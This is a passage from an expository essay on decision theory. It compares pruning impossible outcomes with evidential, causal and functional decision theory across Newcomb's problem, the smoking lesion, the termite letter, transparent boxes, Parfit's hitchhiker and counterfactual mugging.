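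A causal decision theorist will not accept these weights. If the box is full, taking both boxes would make the prediction wrong, so the probability of a right prediction is *q*, the probability that the box is full, for one-boxing and 1 − *q* for two-boxing. With the causal theorist's weights, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whether the predictor is fallible or infallible. Either way of weighting the columns gives the same recommendation for a perfect predictor as for a nearly perfect one. The recommendation jumps only if someone uses the causal theorist's weights for a fallible predictor and the evidential theorist's weights for an infallible one.

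A forum commenter who favoured pruning denied that the perfect and imperfect cases have to agree. The commenter argued that reasoning from an imperfect predictor to a perfect one assumes that the limit is continuous, which can fail, just as a circle never becomes a line however large it grows. The LessWrong post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* assumes the opposite, that the predictor's accuracy can be as high as one likes without changing the nature of the problem.

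The commenter is right that continuity needs an argument, but there is one here, because the expected payoffs are simple functions of *p* that approach $1 million and $1,000 as *p* approaches 1. The number of possible outcomes does change abruptly, from four at every accuracy between 0 and 1 to two at 1. So a pruner who wants to keep the jump must hold that whether an outcome is possible matters to a choice, beyond how probable it is. The analogy with the circle gives no reason to think so.

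One better reason to treat a perfect predictor as special is that perfect accuracy may be evidence about how the predictor works. Dilip Ninan pointed out in 2006 that a very small suspicion of causal influence is enough to make a causal decision theorist one-box. If there is a probability *c* that the choice causes the contents of the box, one-boxing gains $1,000,000*c* in expectation and gives up $1,000, so it is better once *c* is above 0.001. A flawless record might well raise someone's suspicion past one in a thousand when a good record would not. This would explain why someone switches to one-boxing near perfect accuracy, but the switch would come from a change in their beliefs about the causal facts, which CDT can handle without deleting any outcomes.

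Another reason is that "cannot be wrong" may mean more than "is certain to be right". Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes evaluating an act by considering possible worlds where the agent performs it and everything that the decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. Suppose the box is full. If the predictor is certain to be right but could possibly err, there are still possible worlds where the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. If the predictor cannot possibly err, there are no such worlds, so the value of taking both boxes is undefined. A similar difficulty led Pruss to drop incompatible hypotheses, and Ahmed has used a bet on the past to press the difficulty against CDT. It gives a causal theorist some reason to treat the case where error is impossible separately, but no reason to choose one-boxing in it.

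### From deletion to low probabilities

The obvious repair is to keep all four outcomes and give the unlikely ones a low weight. The weights can't be attached to the columns alone. If the opaque box is full with probability *q* in both rows, then the outcome in which a two-boxer finds it full has weight *q*, and the outcome in which a one-boxer finds it empty has weight 1 − *q*. These add up to 1, so at least one mismatched outcome keeps half the weight or more. To make both of them unlikely, the agent needs a separate set of weights for each row:

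| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Two-boxes | 1 − *p* | *p* |

Each entry is the probability of the circumstance given the act. Multiplying each entry by its payoff and adding along the row gives the same two formulas as before, which are EDT's. When *p* = 1, the mismatched outcomes have zero weight, so the result is the same as deleting them. As *p* falls below 1, the result changes smoothly, so down-weighting removes the jump. But a pruner who down-weights outcomes this way is using evidential decision theory.

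FDT gives the same numbers but calculates them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares use a graph like the one for the opponent who matches the player 80% of the time, with a random factor that makes the prediction differ from the agent's output 1% of the time. They compare such an error to a cosmic ray striking one of two calculators doing the same sum. The possibility of error weakens the prediction's dependence on the output but doesn't remove it. If the agent sets the output to one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99, and if she sets it to two-boxing, the probability is 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

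One might object that an FDT agent who knows all this should be 99% sure that the box is full, and so should change her mind and take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she would still evaluate two-boxing by supposing that her decision function outputs two-boxing. In that hypothetical, the predictor would probably have foreseen the change of mind and left the box empty.

EDT and FDT agree here because the agent's decision function is the only thing in the graph that influences both the act and the prediction. Learning that the agent one-boxes therefore raises the probability of a full box by as much as setting her output to one-boxing does. As long as that holds, changing the prizes or the predictor's accuracy won't make the theories disagree, so we can't use Newcomb's problem to tell whether someone who down-weights unlikely outcomes has recognised a logical connection or merely noticed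 a correlation.

EDT and FDT recommend different choices if the agent is already certain that she will two-box. An EDT agent who gives one-boxing a probability of zero cannot calculate an expected payoff conditional on it, so she two-boxes. An FDT agent can still set her output to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with noticing in 1977 that extreme beliefs of this kind can make an EDT agent do anything. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, avoids the problem by assuming that nobody is ever completely certain of a choice they have yet to make, because whatever makes the decision might change slightly in the last few seconds.

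Hoang's version of the problem shows that a predictor's overall accuracy can reveal little. The predictor uses its data to estimate the probability that Alice will one-box. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with that probability, and fills the box if it lands heads. Suppose Alice thinks she is 70% likely to one-box, and believes that the predictor has exactly the same information. She then knows its estimate is also 70%, so the box is full with probability 0.7 whatever she does. One-boxing is worth $700,000 and two-boxing $701,000, so she should two-box even under EDT.

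The coin will still match her choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), well above the 50.05% that seemed enough. That threshold applies only if the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. The coin is right 70% of the time if she one-boxes and 30% of the time if she two-boxes, so her choice is no evidence about what is in the box.

Suppose instead that the predictor has seen something that Alice hasn't, and that its estimate of the probability that she one-boxes is either 90% or 10%, which she thinks equally likely. One-boxing would be evidence that the estimate was 90%. A full box is therefore 82% likely if she one-boxes and 18% likely if she two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000. Hoang proves that, in general, one-boxing is better only if Alice expects the predictor's additional data to reduce its uncertainty about her choice enough.

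### Wolpert and Benford's two models

Wolpert and Benford think that the two camps are solving different problems. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and describe each by how they break up the joint probability of the choice *y* and the prediction *g*:

- Fearful: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) P(*y*)
- Realist: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y*) P(*g*)

In Fearful's model, the predictor's method fixes the probability of each prediction given each choice, and the player sets only the probability of each choice. In Realist's model, the player sets the probability of each choice and the predictor independently sets the probability of each prediction. Fearful maximises expected payoff by one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough, while Realist maximises it by two-boxing whatever the predictor does. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two models are incompatible and conclude that the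 paradox comes from not specifying which model applies.

If the player is free to ignore the prediction, in the sense that the choice and the prediction are independent, the predictor can't freely set its accuracy. Its accuracy about one-boxers is then the probability that it predicts one-boxing, and its accuracy about two-boxers is the probability that it predicts two-boxing, so the two add up to 1. A predictor that is 99% accurate about both kinds of player therefore does not fit Realist's model.

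Wolpert and Benford also claim that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. This is true of the clash between the models, which arises for any predictor whose two accuracies don't add up to 1, but not of Fearful's choice, since she should two-box if the predictor is no better than chance. So the claim doesn't support treating a perfect predictor differently or answer the objection that deletion leads to the jump.

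Wolpert and Benford's diagnosis works less well for a careful causal decision theorist, who can accept Fearful's joint distribution as a description of what players do and what they find. She thinks a choice should also depend on which of the two variables causes the other. Wolpert and Benford report that the paradox is unchanged if the "prediction" comes after the choice, because nothing in their models depends on the order. In causal decision theory, the order can matter. If somebody fills the box after watching the player choose, the choice causes the contents, and a causal decision theorist takes one box. A joint distribution leaves out the direction of causation, as does a pruned table.

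### Predictors in ordinary life

Because the threshold is low, problems like Newcomb's may be common. Soares argued in a follow-up to his essay that people normally face such problems. People form impressions of one another within moments and leak information about how they will act through facial expressions, posture and habit. These impressions are often wrong, but in his view they only have to be better than chance to cause trouble for CDT.

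His example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they act boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if they act timidly. If they act boldly, the interviewer laughs at them, which is as bad as losing $10. People who know they will be timid seem shy, and people who know they will be bold seem confident. CDT recommends timidity, because boldness can only lead to embarrassment. Deleting the combinations that don't occur leaves $100,000 for boldness and nothing for timidity.

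One reader suggested that the candidate's fear of ridicule might explain both the shy manner and the timid behaviour. In that case, forcing oneself to act boldly would not have produced a confident manner, and timidity is the right choice. Another reader objected that a correlation between the signal and the act is not enough, because the signal must also be one that would have differed if the person had been going to act differently. Soares agreed and edited his essay to make this clear.

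Others doubt that realistic cases exist. According to the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* rejects most of the proposed examples and admits only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The blogger replies that nobody needs to find an actual predictor, because a person faces Newcomb's problem as soon as they believe that someone has predicted their choice. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a more recent blog post that draws on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, argues instead that anyone who believes they are in a proper Newcomb problem has made an error and should give up the belief. That advice is plausible for infallible predictors but harder to apply to an interviewer who reads people slightly better than chance, since it is not irrational to believe in one.

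A commenter on Soares's follow-up invented a fallible predictor, and the example shows what is missing from the percentages. Mr. Psi invites guests to his mansion, where his assistant interviews them for hours about their lives and opinions. He then offers them a transparent box with $1 and an opaque box that may hold $1,000. Of 185 guests who took only the opaque box, 40 found the $1,000, for an average of $216. Of 278 who took both, 31 found it, for an average of $113. A guest who knows only these figures cannot rule out any outcome as impossible. If she weights each outcome by how often it followed each choice, she will take one box.

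Mr. Psi then lets her look through his files, and she discovers that he ignores every answer except the one about belief in God. He puts $1,000 in the box for believers and nothing in it for atheists. If she knows which she is, she knows what is in the box, and leaving the dollar behind gains her nothing. Although the record of the 463 earlier guests is unchanged, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents under EDT. Under FDT, the contents never depended on her decision function. She should therefore now take both boxes under both theories, as under CDT.

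## The smoking lesion and the termite letter

Mr. Psi's guest could ignore his record once she knew how he filled the box. In the smoking lesion problem and the termite letter, the agent knows from the start that her choice doesn't affect what she cares about most, through a prediction or in any other way. The table of outcomes still looks much like Newcomb's, but pruning it in the same way leads to choices that CDT and FDT both reject.

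### The smoking lesion

In the 1950s, when people learned that smokers got far more cancer than non-smokers, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the disease and the desire to smoke. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the companies assumed that anyone who believed this would keep smoking. But under EDT, smokers who believed it should still have quit, because smoking would be a sign that they had the gene. Brian Skyrms's 1980 smoking lesion problem has the same structure, with a lesion in place of the gene.

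In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and she cannot check whether she has the lesion. Her expected payoffs are:

| | No lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | $990,000 | $10,000 |
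| Smokes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining in each column. Smoking does not cause the lesion, so CDT assigns the lesion the same probability in both rows and recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares give their EDT agent a model in which everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody else does. She expects $990,000 from refraining and $11,000 from smoking, so she refrains.

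One-boxing and two-boxing have exactly these values when the predictor is 99% accurate, because this is the model for Newcomb's problem with its parts renamed, so that a full box becomes survival. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and not smoking.

An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The predictor has a model of her decision function, so when she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction. The lesion has no such model. Yudkowsky and Soares represent the lesion as a difference in what the agent wants. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't, so she doesn't know which of two decision functions she is running. If the lesion has probability *p*, setting the output of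 the function that lesion carriers run leaves *p* unchanged. That output controls what she does only if she has the lesion, so smoking is better by $1,000*p*.

### Deleting the mismatched cells

If smoking and the lesion always go together, someone who prunes this table will delete the cells for smoking without the lesion and refraining with it. That leaves $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the pruner refrains, while CDT and FDT still recommend smoking.

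The problem exactly parallels Newcomb's if the lesion always causes cancer and nobody else gets it. Refraining then pays $1,000,000 without the lesion and nothing with it, and smoking pays $1,000 more in each case. After pruning, only $1,000,000 and $1,000 remain, as they do with a perfect predictor, so a rule that uses only the pruned table must select the same row in both problems. FDT selects the first row (one-boxing) in Newcomb's problem and the second (smoking) here, so no such rule can agree with FDT on both.

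The remaining cells don't show why the others were removed. A different decision would have come with a different prediction in the predictor case, but a lesion carrier who decided not to smoke would still have the lesion. Pruning deletes that combination, which an FDT agent needs when she asks what would happen if lesion carriers decided not to smoke.

A table of possible outcomes lists the combinations of act and circumstance that can occur. A map of dependence must also specify what else would be different if the agent's act or decision function were different. One can derive the table from a complete map, but not the map from the table. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) similarly describes the theories as ways of building a hypothetical world around each act. An EDT agent, for example, imagines even her own genes changing with the act.

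A defender of pruning could object that a smoker without the lesion is possible, though unheard of. Keeping all four cells would lead to smoking, by dominance, but the pruner would then need a reason to go on deleting mismatches in Newcomb's problem. If both problems take place in a deterministic world, the laws of physics and the state of the agent's body may rule out a smoker without the lesion as firmly as they rule out a mistaken prediction. The difference is that a perfect prediction and the choice come from the same computation, which cannot have two outputs. A pruner who deletes only mismatches between outputs of the same computation will smoke and one-box, but has to know about the shared computation before deleting anything.

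A commenter under the LessWrong post *The Smoking Lesion* accepts that the agent shouldn't smoke, and thinks that refraining improves her chances of avoiding cancer in the same sense as one-boxing improves her chances of getting a million. A reader of another post, *decisions are not about changing the world*, thought the core of the problem was recognising that the probability of the lesion is independent of smoking. The two readers may be using different senses of independence. Schwarz's textbook calls a circumstance causally independent of an act if the act doesn't influence it, and probabilistically independent if learning of the act wouldn't change its probability. The lesion is causally but not probabilistically independent of smoking.

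### The tickle defence

Many defenders of EDT would rather show that their theory permits smoking. They argue that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice whether she wants to. Her urge is already evidence of the lesion, and acting on it gives her no further evidence. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the urge, or "tickle". In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger attributes it to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, who wanted EDT to take account of causal concerns within deliberation.

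Suppose half the population feels the urge. Among people with the urge, 90% have the lesion and 80% smoke. Among the rest, 10% have the lesion and 20% smoke. Suppose that within each group, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion. Overall, 74% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers have it. With the payoffs above, an EDT agent who ignores whether she has the urge values refraining at $735,200 and smoking at $265,800. If she notices the urge, her probability of having the lesion is 90% whether or not she smokes. Refraining is then worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so she smokes.

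The defence fails if smoking and the lesion match perfectly. It assumes that an agent who feels the urge is equally likely to have the lesion whether she smokes or refrains, so her choice tells her nothing more about whether she has it. A perfect match requires that probability to be 1 if she smokes and 0 if she refrains. She can't believe both while giving each act some chance of happening.

She could avoid the contradiction if the urge also matched the lesion perfectly. Noticing the urge would then make her certain that she had the lesion and would smoke. EDT cannot evaluate an act with probability zero, so she would smoke without having compared smoking with refraining. A pruner in her position would delete the whole row for refraining, the same mistake Drescher's pedestrian made.

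An evidentialist can still doubt that a perfect match between smoking and the lesion would apply to her. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, such a match would arise among FDT agents, since those with the lesion would smoke and the others would not. If everyone followed EDT and refrained, smoking and the lesion would not be correlated, and an EDT agent would lose her reason to refrain. For the problem to persist, she has to be unsure of her own desires and live among people who, unknown to her, decide differently. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous reader of the FDT paper suggested that many decision problems involving perfect prediction might be internally inconsistent. That worry also applies to this version of the smoking lesion, although the lesion predicts nothing.

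Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They argue against EDT using a different problem, where the tickle defence does not help it.

### The termite letter

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and perfectly predicts how the owner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is the case:

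- The house has no termites, and the owner will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The owner has just received the letter, which explains this arrangement. The problem is often called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, would object to the name, because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

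With the letter in her hand, the owner could draw this table:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 (not possible) |
| Refuses | $0 (not possible) | −$1,000,000 |

Pruning the table leaves a loss of $1,000 for paying and $1,000,000 for refusing, so someone who prunes it pays. Under EDT, the owner also pays, because paying would be conclusive evidence that the house is free of termites. Under CDT, she refuses, because paying would cost her $1,000 whether or not the house has termites.

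An FDT agent refuses as well. Her decision function affects whether the predictor sends the letter and whether she pays, but it does not affect the termites. Let *q* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Four situations are then possible:

| | Termites (probability *q*) | No termites (probability 1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
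| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An owner who would pay has an expected loss of 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), and one who would refuse has an expected loss of 1,000,000*q*. Refusing is therefore better by 1,000(1 − *q*). If the probability of termites is 1%, the expected loss is $10,990 for the owner who would pay and $10,000 for the one who would refuse.

The difference was much larger in the original version, in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An artificial agent that plays the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who has read its source code asks for $100 million under the same kind of arrangement. The agent's expected loss is $100.2 million if it would pay and $0.6 million if it would refuse.

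The FDT agent's table is also pruned, since it leaves out the owner who has termites, receives the letter and pays. But because the table includes the cases without a letter, each row still has two outcomes, and termites are equally likely in both rows. Deleting those cases leaves only the good outcome in the row for paying and only the bad one in the row for refusing. To keep them, the owner has to evaluate the policy from a standpoint before the letter arrived. A CDT agent refuses without doing this, so the argument for refusing does not depend on it.

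The two theories also disagree about what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose an agent with termites receives the letter and refuses to pay. A CDT agent will say that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter, which means that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent will say that the letter would never have arrived. Both will say that the house would still have had termites.

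The title of MIRI's exchange, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, could mislead someone about this case. An owner who would pay does make it impossible to have termites and receive the letter, which is one bad outcome, but she is still just as likely to have termites.

### How the letter creates the correlation

Imagine 10,000 homeowners, of whom half would pay and half would refuse. One house in a hundred has termites, regardless of what its owner would do:

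| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 50 | 4,950 |
| Would refuse | 50 | 4,950 |

The predictor writes to the 4,950 owners who would pay and have no termites, and to the 50 who would refuse and have them. Among these 5,000 recipients, paying correlates perfectly with having no termites. Among all 10,000 owners, the infestation rate is 1% both for those who would pay and for those who would refuse. The predictor creates the correlation by choosing whom to write to, without changing the condition of any house. In total, the owners who would pay lose $54.95 million and those who would refuse lose $50 million, a difference equal to the $4.95 million that the predictor collects.

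Self-knowledge doesn't remove this correlation. An owner may notice a strong inclination to pay, but as long as she thinks she might still refuse, paying means no termites and refusing means termites. The same conflict defeats the tickle defence when smoking and the lesion match perfectly, but here the owner has good reason to believe in the match, because she knows the predictor is accurate and honest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Jeffrey's ratification procedure, which tests whether an agent would still endorse an act after deciding on it, doesn't help either, because an owner who expects to pay still prefers paying. Only an owner who gives paying a probability of zero is safe, because she can't consider it. They conclude that a theory of choice can't be right if it works only when somebody first convinces the agent that she will choose correctly.

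A pruner who handles fallible predictors by giving unlikely cells a low probability also has trouble with the letter. Suppose the predictor's forecast is right 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites, and termites have a probability of 1%. Given the letter, the probability of termites is about 0.01% if the owner pays and 50% if she refuses. Weighting the cells by these probabilities, as EDT does, gives an expected loss of about $1,100 for paying and $500,000 for refusing, so she pays. Under FDT, she still refuses, because a policy of paying costs about $980 on average and doesn't prevent termites.

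If the pruner only deletes impossible cells, it has none to delete, so dominance leads to refusing to pay. With a fallible predictor, therefore, neither method agrees with FDT on both problems. Down-weighting agrees with it only on Newcomb's problem, and deletion plus dominance only on the letter.

### Whether the owner should pay

An evidentialist can defend paying by pointing out that the owner is choosing for herself, not for 10,000 people. Among people who have received the letter, as she has, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers use the same kind of comparison when they argue that they end up richer than two-boxers. If the comparison is a good argument for one-boxing, the evidentialist may ask why it isn't also a good argument for paying.

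A defender of FDT will reply that the comparison has to include everyone who might have received a letter. Owners who would refuse to pay do better among all homeowners, just as one-boxers do better among all the people who face Newcomb's predictor. The refusers' advantage doesn't show up among recipients because the predictor never writes to an owner who would pay and has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a competent predictor can therefore exploit EDT agents, taking money from them by arranging for them to receive good news.

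The evidentialist can accept most of this. Before any letter arrives, deciding to refuse would not be evidence of termites, so an EDT agent would pay up to $990 to commit herself to refusing. Once she has the letter, her evidence has changed, and she thinks it reasonable to act on the new evidence. A causal decision theorist has to defend a similar reversal in Newcomb's problem, where she would commit to taking one box before the prediction but take both after it.

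Even so, refusing seems the better choice. Both sides agree that paying would not remove any termites, and the evidentialist's only reason for paying is that it would indicate there are none. One can hold that a choice should bring about good outcomes, not merely indicate them, without believing anything about decision functions. But an evidentialist can reject this principle without contradicting herself, and the homeowners' losses will not persuade her if she thinks that only the recipients' losses are relevant.

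### Where knowledge of dependence comes from

In each of these problems, the description tells us how the match arises. Someone who only saw the results would find the same pattern in all of them:

| Problem | Why the mismatches are missing | Pruner's choice | FDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The predictor models the decision | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Smoking lesion | The lesion causes the desire to smoke | Refrains | Smokes |
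| Termite letter | The predictor selects who receives a letter | Pays | Refuses |

Experiments are the usual way to distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers could toss a coin to decide who smokes, and if smoking is harmless, cancer will be equally common in both groups. In the same experiment on Newcomb's problem, a coin tossed after the prediction would decide how many boxes each player takes. If the predictor had forecast the players' own decisions, full boxes would also be equally common in both groups. The coin replaces the player's decision, so the act is no longer correlated with the prediction or with her desires. Such an experiment can show that the act has no causal influence, but it can't distinguish a predictor from a lesion.

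A more informative experiment would change how people decide, not just what they do. Researchers might persuade some players to one-box before the predictor studies them, and persuade some smokers to quit before any cancer develops. These players would find the box full more often, but the former smokers would get cancer just as often. Yudkowsky makes the same point with binding commitments. A CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would see no benefit in binding herself not to smoke.

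This is evidence that the two problems differ, but a causal decision theorist can explain the difference without subjunctive dependence, because the persuasion and the commitment both come before the prediction and cause it to change. Neither experiment can show that a player who decides after the prediction should treat it as depending on her decision.

FDT needs that further claim, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that establishing it from data is an open problem. Their formal definition avoids the problem by giving the agent the map of dependence as an input, and they were unsure whether Pearl's framework could be extended to solve it. They think people manage reasonably well without a formal method, because people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to consider how their choices bear on those predictions.

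EDT needs less information than causal decision theory. Topper observes that correlations are fairly easy to find, while causation is hard to determine. He describes a cleaning robot that moves around a grid and sucks up dirt. EDT works well for the robot because its actions are correlated only with their effects. Pruning needs even less information, only a list of combinations that never occur. A homeowner who relied on such a list would notice that nobody who received the letter and paid had ever found termites, so she would send the $1,000.

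## Choosing after seeing the outcome

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees the contents of both boxes before she chooses. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it predicts that she will take just that box if she sees it full. Suppose the predictor cannot be wrong, and the agent sees the million. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is that she should take both boxes. Whether a pruner agrees depends on what she deletes before comparing her options.

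### Three ways to prune the same problem

The table starts with the same four cells as in the original problem, with one column for a full large box and one for an empty one. If the agent deletes whatever conflicts with her seeing that the large box is full, the column for an empty box disappears. That leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so she takes both.

She could also use the predictor's accuracy. If she were going to take both boxes on seeing the large one full, the predictor would have left it empty, so $1,001,000 is impossible too. The only cell left is the one where she takes just the large box and gets $1 million. This isn't a reason to take one box, because she has deleted a whole row, as the pedestrian did, and has nothing to compare that cell with. She can't keep one outcome for each act, because every outcome of taking both boxes conflicts with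 either what she sees or the predictor's accuracy.

She could instead set aside what she has seen for the moment and compare policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation she might make. If her policy is to take only the large box when she sees that it is full, the predictor fills it and she gets $1,000,000. If her policy is to take both boxes, the predictor leaves the large box empty and she gets $1,000. The first policy is better, and following it now means taking only the large box.

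The third result differs because she applies the predictor's accuracy to policies instead of acts, and compares the policies before using her observation. The order in which she crosses out cells makes no difference by itself.

Down-weighting, which removed the jump in the original problem, does not help here. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Once the agent has seen the million, the large box is full with probability 1 whatever she chooses, so EDT and CDT each value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only the large box at $1,000,000.

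With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent who sees a full box should be certain that she will take only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude acts with probability zero from their formula for EDT, so she would take one box because no other act remains. Schwarz disputes this exclusion in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that many writers have argued that probabilities conditional on zero-probability events can have values, and he sees no reason why a defined value should rank above an undefined one.

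An FDT agent, by contrast, uses the observation to identify which output of her decision function to vary, the one for a full box, but she does not discard the situations in which the box is empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, the output "take one" gives her a 99% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of an empty large box, in which case she takes the $1,000. Its expected value is $990,010. The output "take both" gives her a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. So she takes one box. Although she can see the million, she evaluates taking both boxes by imagining a situation in which the large box would probably be empty.

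### Outcomes that another policy would reach

The commenter who raised transparent boxes under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* thought that CDT and EDT wrongly eliminate reachable outcomes. An outcome is reachable if some policy leads to it. With a perfect predictor, $1,000,000 and $1,000 are both reachable, but $1,001,000 is not. An agent who sees a full box and prunes by that observation alone keeps the unreachable $1,001,000 and eliminates the $1,000, which is what people who take both boxes get. A causal decision theorist can reply that the $1,000 outcome was reachable only until the predictor filled the box.

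A reader of *“Fake Options”* made a matching objection about the case where the agent sees that the large box is empty. She will think that taking it and getting $1 million is a fake option. But if she therefore takes the $1,000, the predictor was right to leave the large box empty. According to the reader, the million is out of reach only because she is willing to give up on it, so she should take the large box whether or not it is empty, because then it will not be empty.

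This advice depends on a predictor that works differently from Drescher's. The reader's predictor matches the box to what the agent will do on seeing it, and leaves it empty if either content would match. The four possible policies then have these results:

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Drescher's predictor | The reader's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
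| Takes one | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | $0 | No correct prediction |

With Drescher's predictor, taking an empty box is pointless. With the reader's, only someone who would take it gets the million.

A second reader thought the advice made no sense for someone looking at an empty box. This reader argued that if the predictor is infallible, she is bound to take both boxes, and if it is not, she should accept the evidence and take the $1,000. A third suggested that she might be part of the predictor's simulation, and should take only the empty box and expect to stop existing. The second reader replied that she would then have a reason to delay the decision as long as possible. The first reader did not mind what she believed, as long as it didn't change what she would do.

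The first two readers were partly answering different questions. The first was recommending an output for the input "large box empty", which a program has even if it never receives that input. The second wanted to know what a person should do if she really saw the large box empty, which cannot happen to someone who would take only the empty box.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit makes choosing by policy look more natural. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is in the city?

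If she prunes by observation, she deletes the outcomes in which she is still in the desert. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses, as she would under CDT or EDT. But if she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. If the driver detects lies perfectly and she also deletes the outcomes that contradict his accuracy, paying is the only possible act left. If she instead compares policies, and the driver is 99% accurate, paying has an expected loss of $10,990 and refusing has one of $990,000, so she pays.

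Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent-box problem with a different story. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs gives the payoffs for the boxes: $1,001,000 for being rescued and refusing to pay, $1,000,000 for being rescued and paying, and $1,000 for dying. In both problems, the better policy's expected payoff is $979,010 higher. Yet some philosophers think the hitchhiker should pay and the person with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, because one story draws attention to money left in a box and the other to death in the desert. They also mention the moral overtones of betraying someone who saved your life, and conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

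The moral overtones may change the problem itself. If the hitchhiker would mind breaking her promise more than losing $1,000, she has different payoffs and should pay under CDT as well. The feeling that she ought to pay therefore supports choosing by policy only if it persists when we assume that she cares only about money and survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the value of information to argue for taking only one box when both are transparent. Economists generally hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, but an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she cannot see the boxes, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see them, she takes both and expects $11,000. Before the prediction, a blindfold is therefore worth $979,000 to her. An FDT agent has no use for a blindfold, and neither does a CDT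 agent, who takes both boxes with or without it, so this argument works only against EDT.

### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent with the better policy usually benefits from it in the situation she ends up in, but in counterfactual mugging she may not. A trustworthy and perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000 only if she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so the predictor asks her for the money.

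Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The three ways of pruning now give only two results, because the predictor's accuracy rules out neither act:

| | Observation only | Observation and accuracy | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, both full | Takes both | Only taking one remains | Takes one |
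| Hitchhiker in the city, perfect driver | Refuses | Only paying remains | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

If the predictor is perfect, someone who would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full. But someone who would refuse to pay after tails still sees tails as often as anyone else, so refusing is possible. The case for paying therefore has to be that the $10,000 she would have received on heads still matters, even though she knows she won't receive it.

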